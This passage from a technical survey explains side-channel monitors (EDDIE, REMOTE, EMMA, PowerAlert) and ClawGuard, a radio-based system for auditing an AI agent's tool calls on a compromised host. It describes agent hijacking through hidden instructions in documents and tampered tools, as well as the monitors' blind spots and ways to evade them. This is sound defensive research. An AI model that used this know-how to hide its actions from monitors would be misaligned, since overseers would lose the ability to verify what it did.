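Sehatbakhsh and colleagues found that EDDIE's method became unreliable under ordinary variations in equipment and surroundings. One cause was the processor's clock, whose speed differs slightly between boards of the same model and changes with temperature. If the clock speeds up, the loop's peaks move with the clock's peak. They also move further from the clock's peak, because each pass through the loop takes less time. Either change can make EDDIE wrongly detect different code.

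REMOTE corrects for this by converting each frequency f to

f_norm = (f − f_clk)/f_clk

For a loop's main peak, this ratio equals one divided by the number of clock cycles in each pass. In the soldering-iron example, it is 2.41/1,008, or about 1/418. A slightly faster clock shortens the pass but leaves the number of cycles the same, so the ratio hardly changes.

A sharp peak can also become a broad hump when distance weakens the signal or when the passes through a loop vary in length. Humps from different code may overlap enough to look alike, while noise can hide parts of humps that should match. REMOTE therefore first compares the two spectra's total power away from the clock's frequency. If the totals differ by more than 0.5 decibels, or about 12%, it treats the spectra as different. Otherwise it compares their strongest peaks, leaving out frequencies already present when the device was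 idle, and rejects the match if more than half the peaks disagree.

Operating systems also interrupt programs briefly to do other work, such as updating a display. REMOTE analyses the signal in windows of 1 millisecond that overlap by 75%, so an interruption shorter than a window can affect four spectra in a row. REMOTE raises an alarm after five consecutive unfamiliar spectra, which takes 1.25 milliseconds. Waiting for nine would stop the interruptions from causing false alarms but would also miss brief attacks. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues found that interruptions resemble one another, so they trained REMOTE to recognise their signatures and treat the interruptions as permitted work.

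REMOTE also needs no source code or markers. An algorithm groups the training spectra by similarity, and REMOTE records which groups follow which. It has no record of permitted paths that it did not observe in training, so the operator must make sure that the training runs cover the program's normal behaviour.

The equipment was much cheaper than EDDIE's oscilloscope. The software-defined radio cost less than $30, and the whole set-up cost about $35 with a handmade coil held 5 cm above the processor. An antenna that worked from a metre away raised the total to between $100 and $200.

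### Attacks on a syringe pump and other devices

The test closest to an attack on an agent's workflow involved a syringe pump, a medical device that delivers measured doses. Its program reads a command, checks that the command is authentic and then moves the syringe. The researchers exploited a flaw in the program to make it skip the check. The attack reused the pump's own code, so each part of the signal looked legitimate, but REMOTE detected it because the parts came in the wrong order. Reordering an agent's tool calls would be the same kind of change.

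Sehatbakhsh and colleagues ran this attack on four boards with different processors, two running Linux and two with no operating system. REMOTE detected every attack, including those with the antenna 50 cm and 1 m away.

The signal also reflected the size of the dose, because a larger dose takes longer to deliver. In all 25 normal runs, the number of spectra from the syringe's movement corresponded to the actual dose. A monitor could therefore notice an altered dose, but only if it knew the intended one and the difference lasted long enough to measure. This is a rare example of a side channel revealing an argument as well as an action, and it works because the argument determines how long the code runs.

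The team also altered the code of the soldering-iron controller and of a commercial robotic arm, and used a flaw in five MiBench programs to launch either ransomware or a traffic-flooding attack.

| Test | Runs without / with an attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe pump, each board | 25 / 25 | all | none |
| Syringe pump, Arduino over 24 hours | 1,000 / 1,000 | all | 0.3% |
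| Soldering iron, each board | 25 / 25 | all | none |
| MiBench programs, each | 25 / 50 | all | none |
| Robotic arm | 1,000 / 1,000 | about 98.2% | about 0.2% |

Sehatbakhsh and colleagues summarise these results as perfect detection with fewer than 0.1% false positives, but their table supports a somewhat weaker claim. Both tests with 1,000 normal runs had higher false positive rates, and REMOTE missed some attacks on the robotic arm. The smaller tests had too few runs to measure a rate as low as 0.1%, since the true rate could be up to about 11% even with no false alarms in 25 runs. The results are still strong for such cheap equipment, especially since REMOTE needed only seven training runs for most of the programs.

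### How REMOTE performed as conditions changed

The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time. In most of these tests, they also replaced the relevant improvement in REMOTE with EDDIE's approach to that step. The last column below therefore shows how much each improvement contributed and is not a direct test of the original EDDIE system.

| What varied | Test | REMOTE | With EDDIE's approach |
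|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system activity | Syringe pump on a Linux board | No errors | Many false alarms, or missed attacks |
| Distance | Four boards at 5 cm, 50 cm and 1 m | No errors | On the weakest-signal board, 80% of attacks detected at 50 cm and 55% at 1 m |
| Individual board | Trained on one board, tested on 30 of the same model | No errors | Nearly 100% false positives on 13 boards |
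| Time | Hourly tests over 24 hours | No loss of accuracy | Large drops in hours 4–13 and 23–24 |

In the test of individual boards, each board ran the program 20 times with malware and 20 times without. EDDIE's approach worked on the 17 of 30 boards whose clock speeds were close enough to the training board's. On the other 13, none of the peaks fell within the frequency ranges the monitor accepted, so it rejected nearly every normal run. Widening those ranges reduced the false alarms but caused the monitor to miss many attacks. A smaller test on ten Linux boards gave similar results.

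For the day-long test, the researchers trained REMOTE just after switching on the equipment and made 60 recordings every hour. The drops under EDDIE's approach coincided with changes in the room's thermostat setting, probably because temperature affected the crystal that controls the board's clock. The clock's speed changed by less than one part in a million, too little to affect the board's work but enough to cause errors in a monitor without REMOTE's correction.

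The tests varied the surroundings less systematically. All the recordings were made near other electronics, including an active display about 15 cm behind the board, and the day-long test ran amid whatever Wi-Fi and mobile-phone signals were present. Moving the antenna changed the signal strength but barely affected the results. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues also say REMOTE can handle plastic enclosures, but give no separate figures for them.

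These tests show that a reference can remain useful over a day and on other boards of the same model, but not that it works on a different model. REMOTE performed well on four kinds of board, but the researchers trained it separately for each kind.

### What the method needs, and what an agent's host provides

EDDIE and REMOTE assume that the monitor knows which program should be running. The syringe pump's program, for example, has three main parts that normally run in one order. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical devices tend to write programs with few parts and stable transitions, because these are easier to verify. According to *Control Flow Graph Modifications for Improved RF-Based Processor Tracking Performance* (2018), detecting a change as small as a single short block of instructions also requires knowing all the permitted paths between blocks. The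 paper proposes rewriting the monitored program to make its blocks easier to distinguish.

An agent's tool calls follow no fixed path, because its language model chooses each one based on the user's request and the results so far. With 20 tools callable in any order, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five calls. An auditor with a trusted copy of the agent's plan would need to check only one sequence, but would need a new plan for every task. EDDIE gets its permitted order from source code and REMOTE learns it from earlier runs, and neither source can supply a plan that the agent makes during the task.

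The host also runs many permitted programs at once. REMOTE came closest to this in a test that ran ransomware as a separate program on a Linux board. The operating system switched between the ransomware and the normal program about every 10 milliseconds, and REMOTE detected the ransomware in all 25 runs. But only one program was permitted, so any sign of another was suspicious. With several permitted programs, REMOTE would have to work out which one was running at each moment and how far each had got. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues thought this was possible but expected it to take significant effort, and did not attempt it.

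Tracking loops is more promising for tool calls that repeat the same code many times, such as compressing a file or searching a large folder. REMOTE takes 4,000 spectra per second, so a call that lasts a few seconds would give a monitor far more data than the syringe pump's movement, which lasts about 3 milliseconds. Calls that run on another computer would still give the monitor little to measure, and two tools that use the same compression routine could produce the same peaks. Even when the peaks reveal which code is running, they don't show why the agent called it.

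The hardware is another obstacle. The Linux board in most of these experiments has one processor core, while an agent's host usually has several working at the same time. Khan and colleagues left multi-core processors to future research. Zajic and colleagues treated them as a separate task in the CAMELIA project and used a neural network to follow programs on different cores. Ordinary computers also change their clock speed by large amounts to save energy. REMOTE corrects for such changes on the assumption that a pass through a loop takes the same number of clock cycles at any speed. That assumption fails when the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory, because memory doesn't speed up with the processor.

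REMOTE also depends on a clean reference. Small devices rarely receive new software, so one set of recordings can last a long time. If the software changes, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues advise checking that the device is uncompromised before making new recordings. They suggest attestation, in which a device gives evidence of its state to a verifier that does not trust it. A related radio system called EMMA performs attestation. An agent's host may need new recordings often, because its tools and operating system receive frequent updates.

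Sehatbakhsh and colleagues argue that physical signals are much harder for attackers to control than measurements made inside the computer. But Han, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that a determined attacker could run malicious code without alerting monitors that follow a program's flow through side channels such as power.

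## Challenging an untrusted device and listening to its answer: EMMA and PowerAlert

EDDIE and REMOTE monitor whatever program a device is running, so their operators must learn in advance what that program's signal looks like. Attestation avoids much of this difficulty because the verifier, a trusted outside computer, chooses a known task, decides when the device runs it, and checks the result. ClawGuard works more like EDDIE and REMOTE. Gan and colleagues describe it as a passive monitor, which records the host's emissions without giving the host tasks.

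Two research groups combined attestation with a physical signal. EMMA uses radio emissions to check small embedded devices, and PowerAlert uses the processor's supply current to check an ordinary computer.

### Attestation with a stopwatch

In software attestation, a verifier checks a device's program by asking the device to compute a checksum, a short number that depends on the contents of the memory it reads. Each request, called a challenge, includes a new random number, so malware can't reuse an old answer. But malware could still compute the right checksum from a saved clean copy of the program, so the verifier also has to check how the device computed the answer.

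Some processors have security hardware for this purpose. Software attestation uses a time limit instead. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer* (2005), developed a version for an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon processor. The verifier notes the time t₁ when it sends the challenge and the time t₂ when the checksum arrives. It accepts the answer only if the checksum is correct and

t₂ − t₁ ≤ Δt

where Δt is the longest time an unmodified device should need. The researchers made the checksum code as fast as they could, so that any extra work, such as redirecting the code to a clean copy, would delay the answer. They couldn't prove that no faster version existed. They then used Pioneer to protect a program that checked the core of the operating system, and this program detected every publicly known rootkit for version 2.6 of Linux.

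The total response time is a crude measurement, partly because it includes network delays. If honest answers take 99 to 101 milliseconds, the verifier has to accept that whole range, and an attack that adds half a millisecond will often pass. According to *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025), software-only methods need predictable timing, such as that of a wired connection, and are often unsuitable for remote devices.

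The verifier also can't be sure which device answered, because malware on the device could read any secret key stored on it. *SCAtt-man* (Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by sending the challenge and answer as sound between a phone and a smart speaker, so that the owner can hear which device is responding. These sounds are deliberate messages, whereas EMMA measures signals that a device emits unintentionally.

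### What EMMA's radio adds

Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, in *EMMA* (2019), observed that response time is only one side channel among several, and that radio emissions give much more detail about the same calculation. A check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge containing a range of memory addresses, the number of passes the checksum loop should make, and random starting values. It also starts recording the device's radio emissions.
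2. The device interrupts its other work and prepares the calculation, which takes about half a millisecond.
3. The device runs the checksum loop, reading its own program memory in an order that depends on the random values.
4. The device returns the checksum. The verifier compares it with the answer it has computed from its own clean copy of the program, and compares the radio recording with one from a clean device.

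The central operation in the loop is

Cⱼ ← Cⱼ + (M[a] ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁)

Here M[a] is the content of memory at address a, and Cⱼ is one of the ten parts of the checksum. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each part depends on the one before it, so the device can't save time by rearranging the steps or doing several at once. Other lines of the loop mix in the address and a register that shows whether interrupts are off.

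The recording lets the verifier time each stage of the response separately. For the stages before and after the loop, EMMA compares the signal's shape with the reference, much as IDEA does. For the loop, it measures the frequencies of the peaks and corrects for changes in clock speed, as REMOTE does.

The main test device was an Arduino Uno, a small circuit board with a 16 MHz processor. Each part of the checksum took 20 clock cycles, which should produce a peak offset from the clock's frequency by 16/20 = 0.8 MHz. If an attacker added one cycle, the offset would fall to 16/21, or about 0.762 MHz. This 38 kHz shift is far larger than the roughly 1 kHz that EMMA's 1-millisecond windows can resolve.

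EMMA needed about 100 passes through the loop to detect a change this small. The researchers found that EDDIE needed 20 times as many, and the best method based on response time needed more than 100 times as many. They attribute the improvement over EDDIE to a different way of comparing spectra. EMMA also has an easier task, because its checksum code has very steady timing, so it produces sharper peaks than an ordinary application.

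### EMMA's results

The researchers placed a magnetic probe 10 cm above the Arduino and connected it to a $30 software-defined radio. They tested four known classes of attack on attestation, ten times each.

| Attack | What the malware does | Effect on the signal | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory copy | Computes the checksum from a clean copy | Loop's peak moves | 10 of 10 |
| Memory shadow | Does the same with less extra work | Loop's peak moves less | 10 of 10 |
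| Rootkit | Removes itself before the loop starts and returns afterwards | About 8 ms of extra activity before the loop | 10 of 10 |
| Proxy | Forwards the challenge to another computer | At least 0.8 ms of extra activity before the loop | 10 of 10 |

Sehatbakhsh and colleagues reported no false alarms. The rootkit and proxy results best show the value of the radio signal. Both attacks leave the checksum loop unchanged and can account for under 1% of the total response time, so timing the response alone easily misses them. EMMA detects when the loop begins, which exposes extra work done beforehand.

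With only ten runs of each attack and ten clean runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% and the false positive rate as high as 26%. But the attacks shifted the loop's frequency by a consistent amount that was large compared with the variation between clean runs, which makes the results more convincing than the counts alone.

The group also tested the checksum loop on four other boards, including one that ran Linux on a 1 GHz processor. When they added a single instruction to the loop, EMMA detected it every time. They did not repeat the rootkit and proxy attacks on these boards. In a simulation of the Linux board's processor, fetching data from slower memory added less than 0.01% to the running time, because the checksum code and the data it read fit in the processor's fastest memory.

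One radio could serve eight Arduinos in turn, at about $10 per Arduino. With sixteen connected, the signal became too noisy. EMMA raised no false alarms in a 24-hour test with one check per hour. Without the correction for clock speed, false alarms increased sharply after the second hour.

### PowerAlert and an ordinary computer

Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders (2017) designed a similar check, *PowerAlert*, for ordinary computers. They were concerned with attackers who hide in a machine for months, and assumed that such an attacker controlled all the machine's software but could not alter its hardware.

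PowerAlert is a separate box built from a Raspberry Pi. It measures current with a sensor clipped around the cable that supplies the processor, instead of using the processor's own power readings, which an attacker could falsify.

At a random moment, the box generates a new checking program and sends it to the computer. The computer pauses all other tasks, loads the program, and runs it to compute a checksum over randomly chosen parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The computer returns the result, and the box compares it with its own record of the kernel and examines the current it measured in the meantime.

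The processor drew a different current at each stage. On the test machine, an AMD Athlon 64 running Linux, it drew 0.87 amps when idle, 1.36 amps while sending or receiving data, 2.34 amps while loading the program and 1.58 amps while computing the checksum. PowerAlert requires these levels to appear in the right order and to last for the right time. For the checksum stage, the researchers fitted this formula to measurements from the machine:

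t = 1.4 + 0.081N − 0.017c + 0.008Nc

Here t is the expected time in microseconds, N is the number of bytes the program reads, and c is the number of instructions in each pass through its loop. The formula's average error was 5.45 microseconds. PowerAlert measures the current every 2 microseconds and allows a margin of ten times the sum of that error and the sampling interval, or about 75 microseconds.

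That margin determines how much memory each check must read. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need at least four extra instructions per pass to swap clean data in for altered data. With N at 2,331 bytes, those instructions add about 0.008 × 2,331 × 4 = 75 microseconds, just enough to exceed the margin.

PowerAlert uses randomness to make it hard for an attacker to prepare. Pioneer and EMMA use the same checksum code every time, so an attacker can study it and look for a faster version. PowerAlert can generate about 2 × 10²⁶ different programs and is very unlikely to repeat one. An attacker who analyses a new program when it arrives has to use the monitored processor, which changes the current it draws. The attacker also can't predict when the next check will come or which addresses it will cover.

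### How strong the evidence for PowerAlert is

Fawaz and colleagues measured the current levels, the accuracy of the timing formulas and the overhead of each check. A check took about 0.9 milliseconds and ran about once a minute, so a user wouldn't notice it. They also plotted the current from a run with added instructions, and it stayed at the checksum level longer than in a normal run. Their results on detecting an attacker over time come from a ten-day simulation, which makes them weaker evidence than EMMA's tests on real devices.

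Each check also reads only 2,331 bytes of a kernel that occupied about 200 MB, or roughly one part in 90,000. At one check per minute, PowerAlert would have only about a 15% chance of reading a particular altered byte within ten days, even if the attacker never tried to hide the change. Real attacks usually change more than one byte, which raises the chance, but PowerAlert is still better suited to finding a long-term intruder than one who stays for a few hours.

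In the simulation, attackers could lower their risk of detection by pausing their activity, but the most cautious had to stay inactive for up to 70% of the time. In *POWERALERT*, Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders (2018) later analysed the contest using game theory and found that the defender has two optimal strategies, which are to check often and force the attacker to hide, or to check infrequently and keep overhead low.

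PowerAlert assumes that the box has the kernel's correct contents, that the connection between the box and the computer is secure, and that the motherboard has a separate supply cable for the processor. Like REMOTE, it needs a clean reference, and each machine needs its own because current levels vary even between chips.

### What a passed check proves

A passed PowerAlert check is good evidence that the parts of the kernel it read were unmodified at that moment. The check covers only code and data that should never change. Documents, logs and the working memory of running programs change constantly, so the verifier has no correct version to compare them with. Fawaz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can pass a check while an attacker is active, because the attacker's changes may be in memory the check didn't read.

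A check also gives no information about the device's state before or after it. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of sensors that measure electricity use across a city. If the operator checks the sensors' software once a day, malware could falsify the readings all day and restore the original program just before the check. EMMA can detect malware that removes itself after a challenge arrives, but not malware that removed itself beforehand.

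The same paper proposes a partial solution, called RATA, for very small processors. A circuit in the chip records when the program memory last changed, and software can't alter this record. Each attestation answer includes the recorded time, so the verifier learns how long the current program has been in place. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that the verifier compares this time with the time of the last authorised update and treats any later change as suspicious. RATA suits a sensor better than an agent's host, where programs change often and the hardware would need the extra circuit.

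Even a continuous history of a machine's software would not record the machine's actions, because unmodified programs can do harmful things. In the example of the agent that summarises a contract, the attacker could use the host's ordinary file and network software to read the password file and send it away. Software checks before and after the theft could both correctly pass, and neither would show that the agent had made an extra tool call, when the call ran or which file it read.

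Pioneer comes closest to verifying an action. After a successful check, it starts a program the verifier has chosen and guarantees that the program runs without interference. But Seshadri and colleagues require that program to be self-contained, to call no other software and to run with interrupts switched off. Most tool calls can't meet those conditions, because even reading a file or sending an email normally relies on the operating system.

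## How ClawGuard listens to an agent's tool calls

Attestation can show that a host's software is intact, but not which tool calls an agent made with it. Gan and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, designed ClawGuard to detect those calls. Two radios record the host's electromagnetic emissions while the agent works, and a classifier looks for the signatures of particular kinds of work. The full design then compares the sequence of work with the agent's intended workflow. In experiments published in May 2026, the group tested the classifier but not the comparison at scale.

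### What the attacker and the defender can do

Gan and colleagues consider a company whose agent carries out multi-step tasks on its own. An attacker gets the agent's computer to run malicious code, perhaps through hidden instructions in a document, false entries in a database the agent consults, or a tampered tool. The attacker then takes control of the operating system and can forge logs and hide activity from any monitor inside the kernel. The attacker aims to hijack the workflow while keeping it plausible, so that the logs look normal.

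The attacker is assumed to have no physical access, and so can't alter the host's hardware, tamper with the radios or jam them with a transmitter. This is reasonable for malware that arrives over the internet, but less safe where an insider could reach the equipment, because the radios sit only about 2 cm from the host's case.

The defender keeps a trusted record of the intended workflow in a separate store that the host can't alter. The record comes from the agent's original description of the task, before any tool runs. In the contract example, it would list reading the file, summarising it and sending the email.

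ClawGuard's design depends on this record as much as on the radios, but Gan and colleagues assume it exists and do not test a way to produce it. A company could easily write one for a routine that runs the same way every night, but writing one would be harder for a request such as "deal with this morning's email", where the agent plans as it reads. The record also has to be correct when the defender stores it, because if an attacker has already influenced the agent's plan, ClawGuard would compare the host's behaviour with the wrong standard.

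### Software monitors and other projects called ClawGuard

Monitors that run on the host usually assume that an attacker hasn't taken full control of it. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks the processes an agent starts and the files they use, assumes that the kernel is not under an attacker's control. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pauses an agent's sensitive operations until a set of rules or a language model has checked them. These systems get much more detail than a radio can, including which file a program opened. AgentSentinel can also stop an action before it happens, while ClawGuard only listens and produces its result afterwards.

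At least three unrelated software projects share ClawGuard's name:

- Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), at Singapore Management University, use the name for a system that derives rules from the user's request and asks the user to confirm them before the first tool call. It then checks each call's command, file path and network destination against lists of permitted and forbidden patterns. If something matches neither list, the user decides.
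- Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, describe Project ClawGuard, an effort to build several layers of software defence for OpenClaw. Their blueprint includes monitoring from inside the kernel and checking whether the agent's actions match its stated reasoning.
- A ClawGuard plugin for OpenClaw asks a language model to rate the risk of each tool call before it runs. By default, it blocks calls rated high or critical.

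All three mainly defend against attackers who manipulate the agent or its tools. They rely on the host's software to report each call accurately, so they would not solve the problem of a compromised host. Test results for these projects are not evidence about the radio system.

### Why the unit is a skill

The radio monitors EDDIE and REMOTE follow loops that may take less than a microsecond per pass. Research on stealing encryption keys is even finer-grained, down to single bits, while other radio systems identify whole applications. Gan and colleagues chose a unit in between, which they call a skill. A skill is a named tool or routine that runs for several seconds. Their examples include analysing a database, compressing old logs and building a software release.

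In ClawGuard, a "skill" is the work that the radios record, but the word has a different meaning in OpenClaw, the agent software in the group's test equipment. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on users' own devices, and its code had about 388,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, by late August 2026. Its skills are folders of written instructions on how and when the agent should use tools, as OpenClaw's *Creating skills* explains. Following one skill's instructions might involve several tool calls.

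Single instructions are too brief for this equipment to distinguish, because each radio takes a measurement every 50 nanoseconds and a 1.8 GHz processor completes 90 clock cycles in that time. Identifying only the running application would tell an auditor almost nothing about what the agent did, since the same program stays open while it reads files, searches databases and sends email.

Skills run long enough to show broad patterns in hardware use. Compressing a log file keeps the processor busy and produces bursts of reading and writing, while checking a sensor every few seconds leaves long idle gaps. However, two different skills may use the hardware in such similar ways that their patterns are hard to tell apart.

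Gan and colleagues give a condition for telling two skills apart, which amounts to

difference between signatures > drift + noise

Suppose one skill raises the signal in a frequency band by 6 decibels and another raises it by 4. If drift can move a reading by 1.5 decibels and noise can move it by another 1, a reading of 5 decibels could come from either skill. Averaging over a longer recording reduces random noise but helps much less with drift, because a warm machine or a moved antenna may shift the entire recording in the same direction. Much of ClawGuard's processing therefore tries to remove drift.

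### The radios and what they tune to

The prototype uses a temperature sensor and two HackRF One radios, the same model that Pham's group used to look for rootkits. The radios have no electrical or software connection to the host. Gan and colleagues used a laptop as the host for their main experiments and a Raspberry Pi for an additional test. They estimate that the monitoring hardware costs about $1,500.

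The HackRF One can tune from 1 MHz to 6 GHz, according to Great Scott Gadgets' *HackRF One*. ClawGuard runs it at its maximum rate of 20 million samples per second and stores each sample as two 8-bit numbers. A 20-second recording from one radio is therefore 800 megabytes, and recording continuously with both radios would produce about 6.9 terabytes a day. Gan and colleagues say that processing the signal as it arrives reduces this to about 50 gigabytes a day.

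The signals are faint even at 2 cm. In one set of recordings, the typical amplitude was about 1.5 to 3 units on one radio and 3 to 4.5 on the other, out of a maximum of 127. A single sample at that level is very coarse, but half a second of signal contains 10 million samples, so differences in average strength can still be measurable.

At this sampling rate, each radio covers only about 20 MHz of the spectrum, so the choice of frequency matters a great deal. Gan and colleagues wanted one radio to follow the processor and the other the memory. They originally tuned the first to 1.8 GHz, which they associated with the processor's clock, and the second to 105 MHz, which they believed was related to memory.

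They later tested these choices by sweeping from 1 MHz to 3 GHz while the host was idle, busy with calculations or busy with memory. At each frequency f they calculated

Δ_CPU(f) = P_cpu(f) − P_idle(f)

Δ_RAM(f) = P_ram(f) − P_idle(f)

where each P is the median signal power under one of the three conditions, in decibels. A good processor frequency has a high Δ_CPU. A good memory frequency has a high Δ_RAM and responds little to the processor. If the power at some frequency were −70 decibels when idle, −64 during calculations and −69 during memory work, then Δ_CPU would be 6 and Δ_RAM would be 1, and the frequency would suit the processor's radio.

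The first sweep exposed a problem with 1.8 GHz, where part of the signal came from Linux changing the processor's clock speed. A component called a governor chooses that speed, often according to how busy the processor is, and software can switch governors at any time (Wysocki, 2017, *CPU Performance Scaling*). The signal still related to the workload, but a power-saving policy had shaped it.

Gan and colleagues then fixed the clock speed and repeated the sweep, replacing the memory test, which had barely registered, with a program that sorted a large set of data. The strongest memory signal rose from 4.3 decibels above idle to 7.1, or from about 2.7 times the idle power to about 5 times. They chose 80 MHz as the frequency for the processor signal and 800 MHz for the memory signal. They had already made their largest collection, of 12,232 recordings, at the original pair of frequencies, so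 they made a smaller collection at the new pair.

### From a recording to a verdict

ClawGuard starts with a stretch of signal long enough to contain one use of a skill, which is 20 seconds for attack detection. It cuts this stretch into 79 overlapping half-second pieces that begin a quarter of a second apart.

The half-second pieces make brief activity easier to see. If malicious work doubled the signal's power for half a second, the average over 20 seconds would rise by only 2.5%. But at least one piece would contain three-quarters or more of the burst, so that piece's average would rise by at least 75%.

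Each piece contains 20 million samples from the two radios together. ClawGuard reduces them to 320 numbers, or features, of four kinds:

| Features | What they measure | What they help to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral energy | Power in each frequency band | Steady differences in workload |
| Spectral shape | Where the power is centred and how widely it spreads | Structure around the frequency the radio is tuned to |
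| Changes over time | Variation, repetition and bursts in signal strength | The timing of calculation, reading and writing |
| Links between radios | How far the two signals vary together | Work that uses the processor and memory at once |

These features describe the general character of half a second of the computer's work, not the particular instructions or loops that EDDIE and REMOTE are designed to identify.

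The next two steps correct for drift. Gan and colleagues collected their data in cycles, each of which was one pass through a list of skills. In the smaller collection, ten cycles took 98 minutes. Recordings from the same cycle share much of the same temperature and background radio noise, so ClawGuard measures each feature relative to its cycle:

x̃ = (x − μ)/(σ + ε)

Here x is the feature's original value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in that cycle, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 13 becomes about 1.5. If interference adds 4 to every reading in the next cycle, the mean becomes 14 and the same activity produces a reading of 17, which also becomes about 1.5.

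ClawGuard then removes the part of the value that temperature predicts:

x′ = x̃ − (β₀ + β₁T)

T is the temperature, and β₀ and β₁ define a straight line fitted to the training recordings. If the feature usually rises by 0.05 per degree, ClawGuard subtracts an extra 0.5 from its value when the machine is 10 degrees warmer.

The per-cycle correction suits the experiment better than it would suit everyday use. Each cycle in the experiment contained a similar mix of skills, so a change in a feature's average was probably drift. In everyday use, an agent might spend one morning searching files and the next waiting for websites, and the average would change because the work had changed. It is also unclear how Gan and colleagues corrected the cycles they tested on. They tested each cycle with models trained on the other cycles, and say they fitted the correction to training data alone, but that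 data provides no mean for the cycle left out.

After the corrections, ClawGuard ranks the features by how much they differ between kinds of work relative to how much they vary within each kind. This is similar to how Pham's group chose frequency bands. ClawGuard keeps the best 65 features when distinguishing three skills and the best 80 for larger tasks.

The remaining numbers go to a random forest of 500 decision trees, each of which can ask at most 15 questions in a row. Gan and colleagues preferred this to a more complex model because it coped well with small datasets and very different kinds of feature. They trained it for two separate jobs:

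- **Identifying a skill.** The forest gives each piece a probability for every skill on a list. ClawGuard combines these probabilities over the whole recording and picks the skill with the highest result.
- **Detecting an attack.** The forest labels each piece as background, normal work or attack. ClawGuard combines the labels by majority vote, or combines their scores, and calls the recording hijacked if the result passes a threshold.

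The calculation after feature extraction typically takes 18 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the recording to finish, so if an agent sends an email at the start of a 20-second recording, ClawGuard can't raise an alarm until at least 20 seconds later.

### The untested comparison with the plan

A complete audit would reconstruct the agent's sequence of actions from the identified skills and compare it with the trusted record. ClawGuard's design compares them using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the plan is "read, summarise, email" and the radios detect "read, summarise, read, email", the distance is 1 because there is one extra read. Swapping the plan's last two steps would give a distance of 2 under the simplest version, which counts a swap as two replacements.

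ClawGuard's version also accounts for which skills the classifier tends to confuse. A mismatch between two skills with nearly identical signatures is weak evidence of tampering, since the classifier may have mistaken one for the other. Giving such mismatches less weight should reduce false alarms, but it would also make a real substitution between those skills harder to detect.

Gan and colleagues left a large-scale test of this comparison to future work. Their experiments measured how well ClawGuard could identify skills from limited lists and detect attack activity in a recording. The paper's main result, that ClawGuard caught every attack with a false positive rate of 1.16%, comes from the attack detector, which does not compare a sequence with a plan.

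This matters for the types of workflow hijacking that Gan and colleagues set out to detect. The attack detector may recognise what an inserted or substituted call does. But if an attacker makes the agent skip a safety check, or make a payment before an approval, every call that runs may be legitimate. The detector would then have no attack activity to find, and only the comparison with the plan could reveal the problem.

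### How the test recordings were labelled

The group adapted its attacks from those Hu and colleagues created to test AgentSentinel, their software monitor. Its 22 "attack skills" consist of 21 attacks and an idle period for comparison. In ten of the attacks, a tool returns a malicious result. The originals of these ten used imitation web servers, databases and other services, or files with hidden harmful content. The other eleven are named after third-party tools, such as the standard Linux command for deleting files, and probably correspond to Hu and colleagues' tests with tampered versions of common commands.

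Software on the host marked when the work in each recording began and ended. For attacks, it also marked when the malicious part began and ended. Gan and colleagues used these markers to label the recordings and match each half-second piece to the activity it captured. They describe the experiment as a test of whether "properly localized skill and attack intervals" produce different signals.

Knowing these times makes classification much easier. If a skill works for six seconds of a 20-second recording, most of the pieces show background activity, and a majority vote over all of them could miss the skill. Event data lets the researchers focus on those six seconds. The experiments in *Obfuscation Revealed* had a similar advantage.

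Gan and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could not trust such events from a compromised host, and say that a deployed system would take its timing from the trusted workflow record instead. That record can give the order of the steps in advance, but their timing is harder to predict. A website may take half a second or ten seconds to respond, and the language model may take longer over one document than another. The experiments therefore support the claim that some kinds of work can be told apart by their signals when their position in the recording is known. They provide much less evidence that ClawGuard could find those positions without help from the host.

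### What an attacker can still influence

Gan and colleagues write that ClawGuard bases its security on "unforgeable hardware physics". This fairly describes the stored recordings, which malware on the host can't change, but the host's software still affects what the radios pick up.

The group acknowledges that an attacker with full control could change the processor's settings and shape malicious work so that ClawGuard might fail to distinguish it from permitted work. They call the system a physical consistency check and treat the most carefully disguised attacks as an open problem.

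A clean verdict deserves less trust than an alarm because it depends on the assumption that the attacker has not adapted to the monitor. Gan and colleagues left that assumption largely untested. They took their attacks from a collection designed for a software monitor, but their threat model allows for an attacker who controls the whole operating system and knows that the radios are there.

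## What the ClawGuard experiments found

Gan and colleagues tested ClawGuard's attack detector and skill classifier separately. The detector did very well on their largest collection of recordings. The classifier did well with three possible answers but poorly with sixteen. How they collected the recordings affects what both results mean.

### The main result

The group recorded mostly on a laptop and made six collections. The 22 "attack skills" in the table include the idle period.

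| Collection | Host | Contents | Size | Length of each recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Laptop | 16 ordinary skills, 22 attack skills | 12,232 recordings | Mixed |
| Three skills | Laptop | 3 ordinary skills | 123 recordings | 8 seconds |
| Sixteen skills | Laptop | 16 ordinary skills | 1,529 recordings | 8 seconds |
| Attack pilot | Laptop | 22 attack skills | 299 recordings | 20 seconds |
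| New frequencies | Laptop | 22 attack skills, idle periods | 550 files from two radios | 20 seconds |
| Raspberry Pi | Raspberry Pi | 22 attack skills | 155 recordings | 20 seconds |

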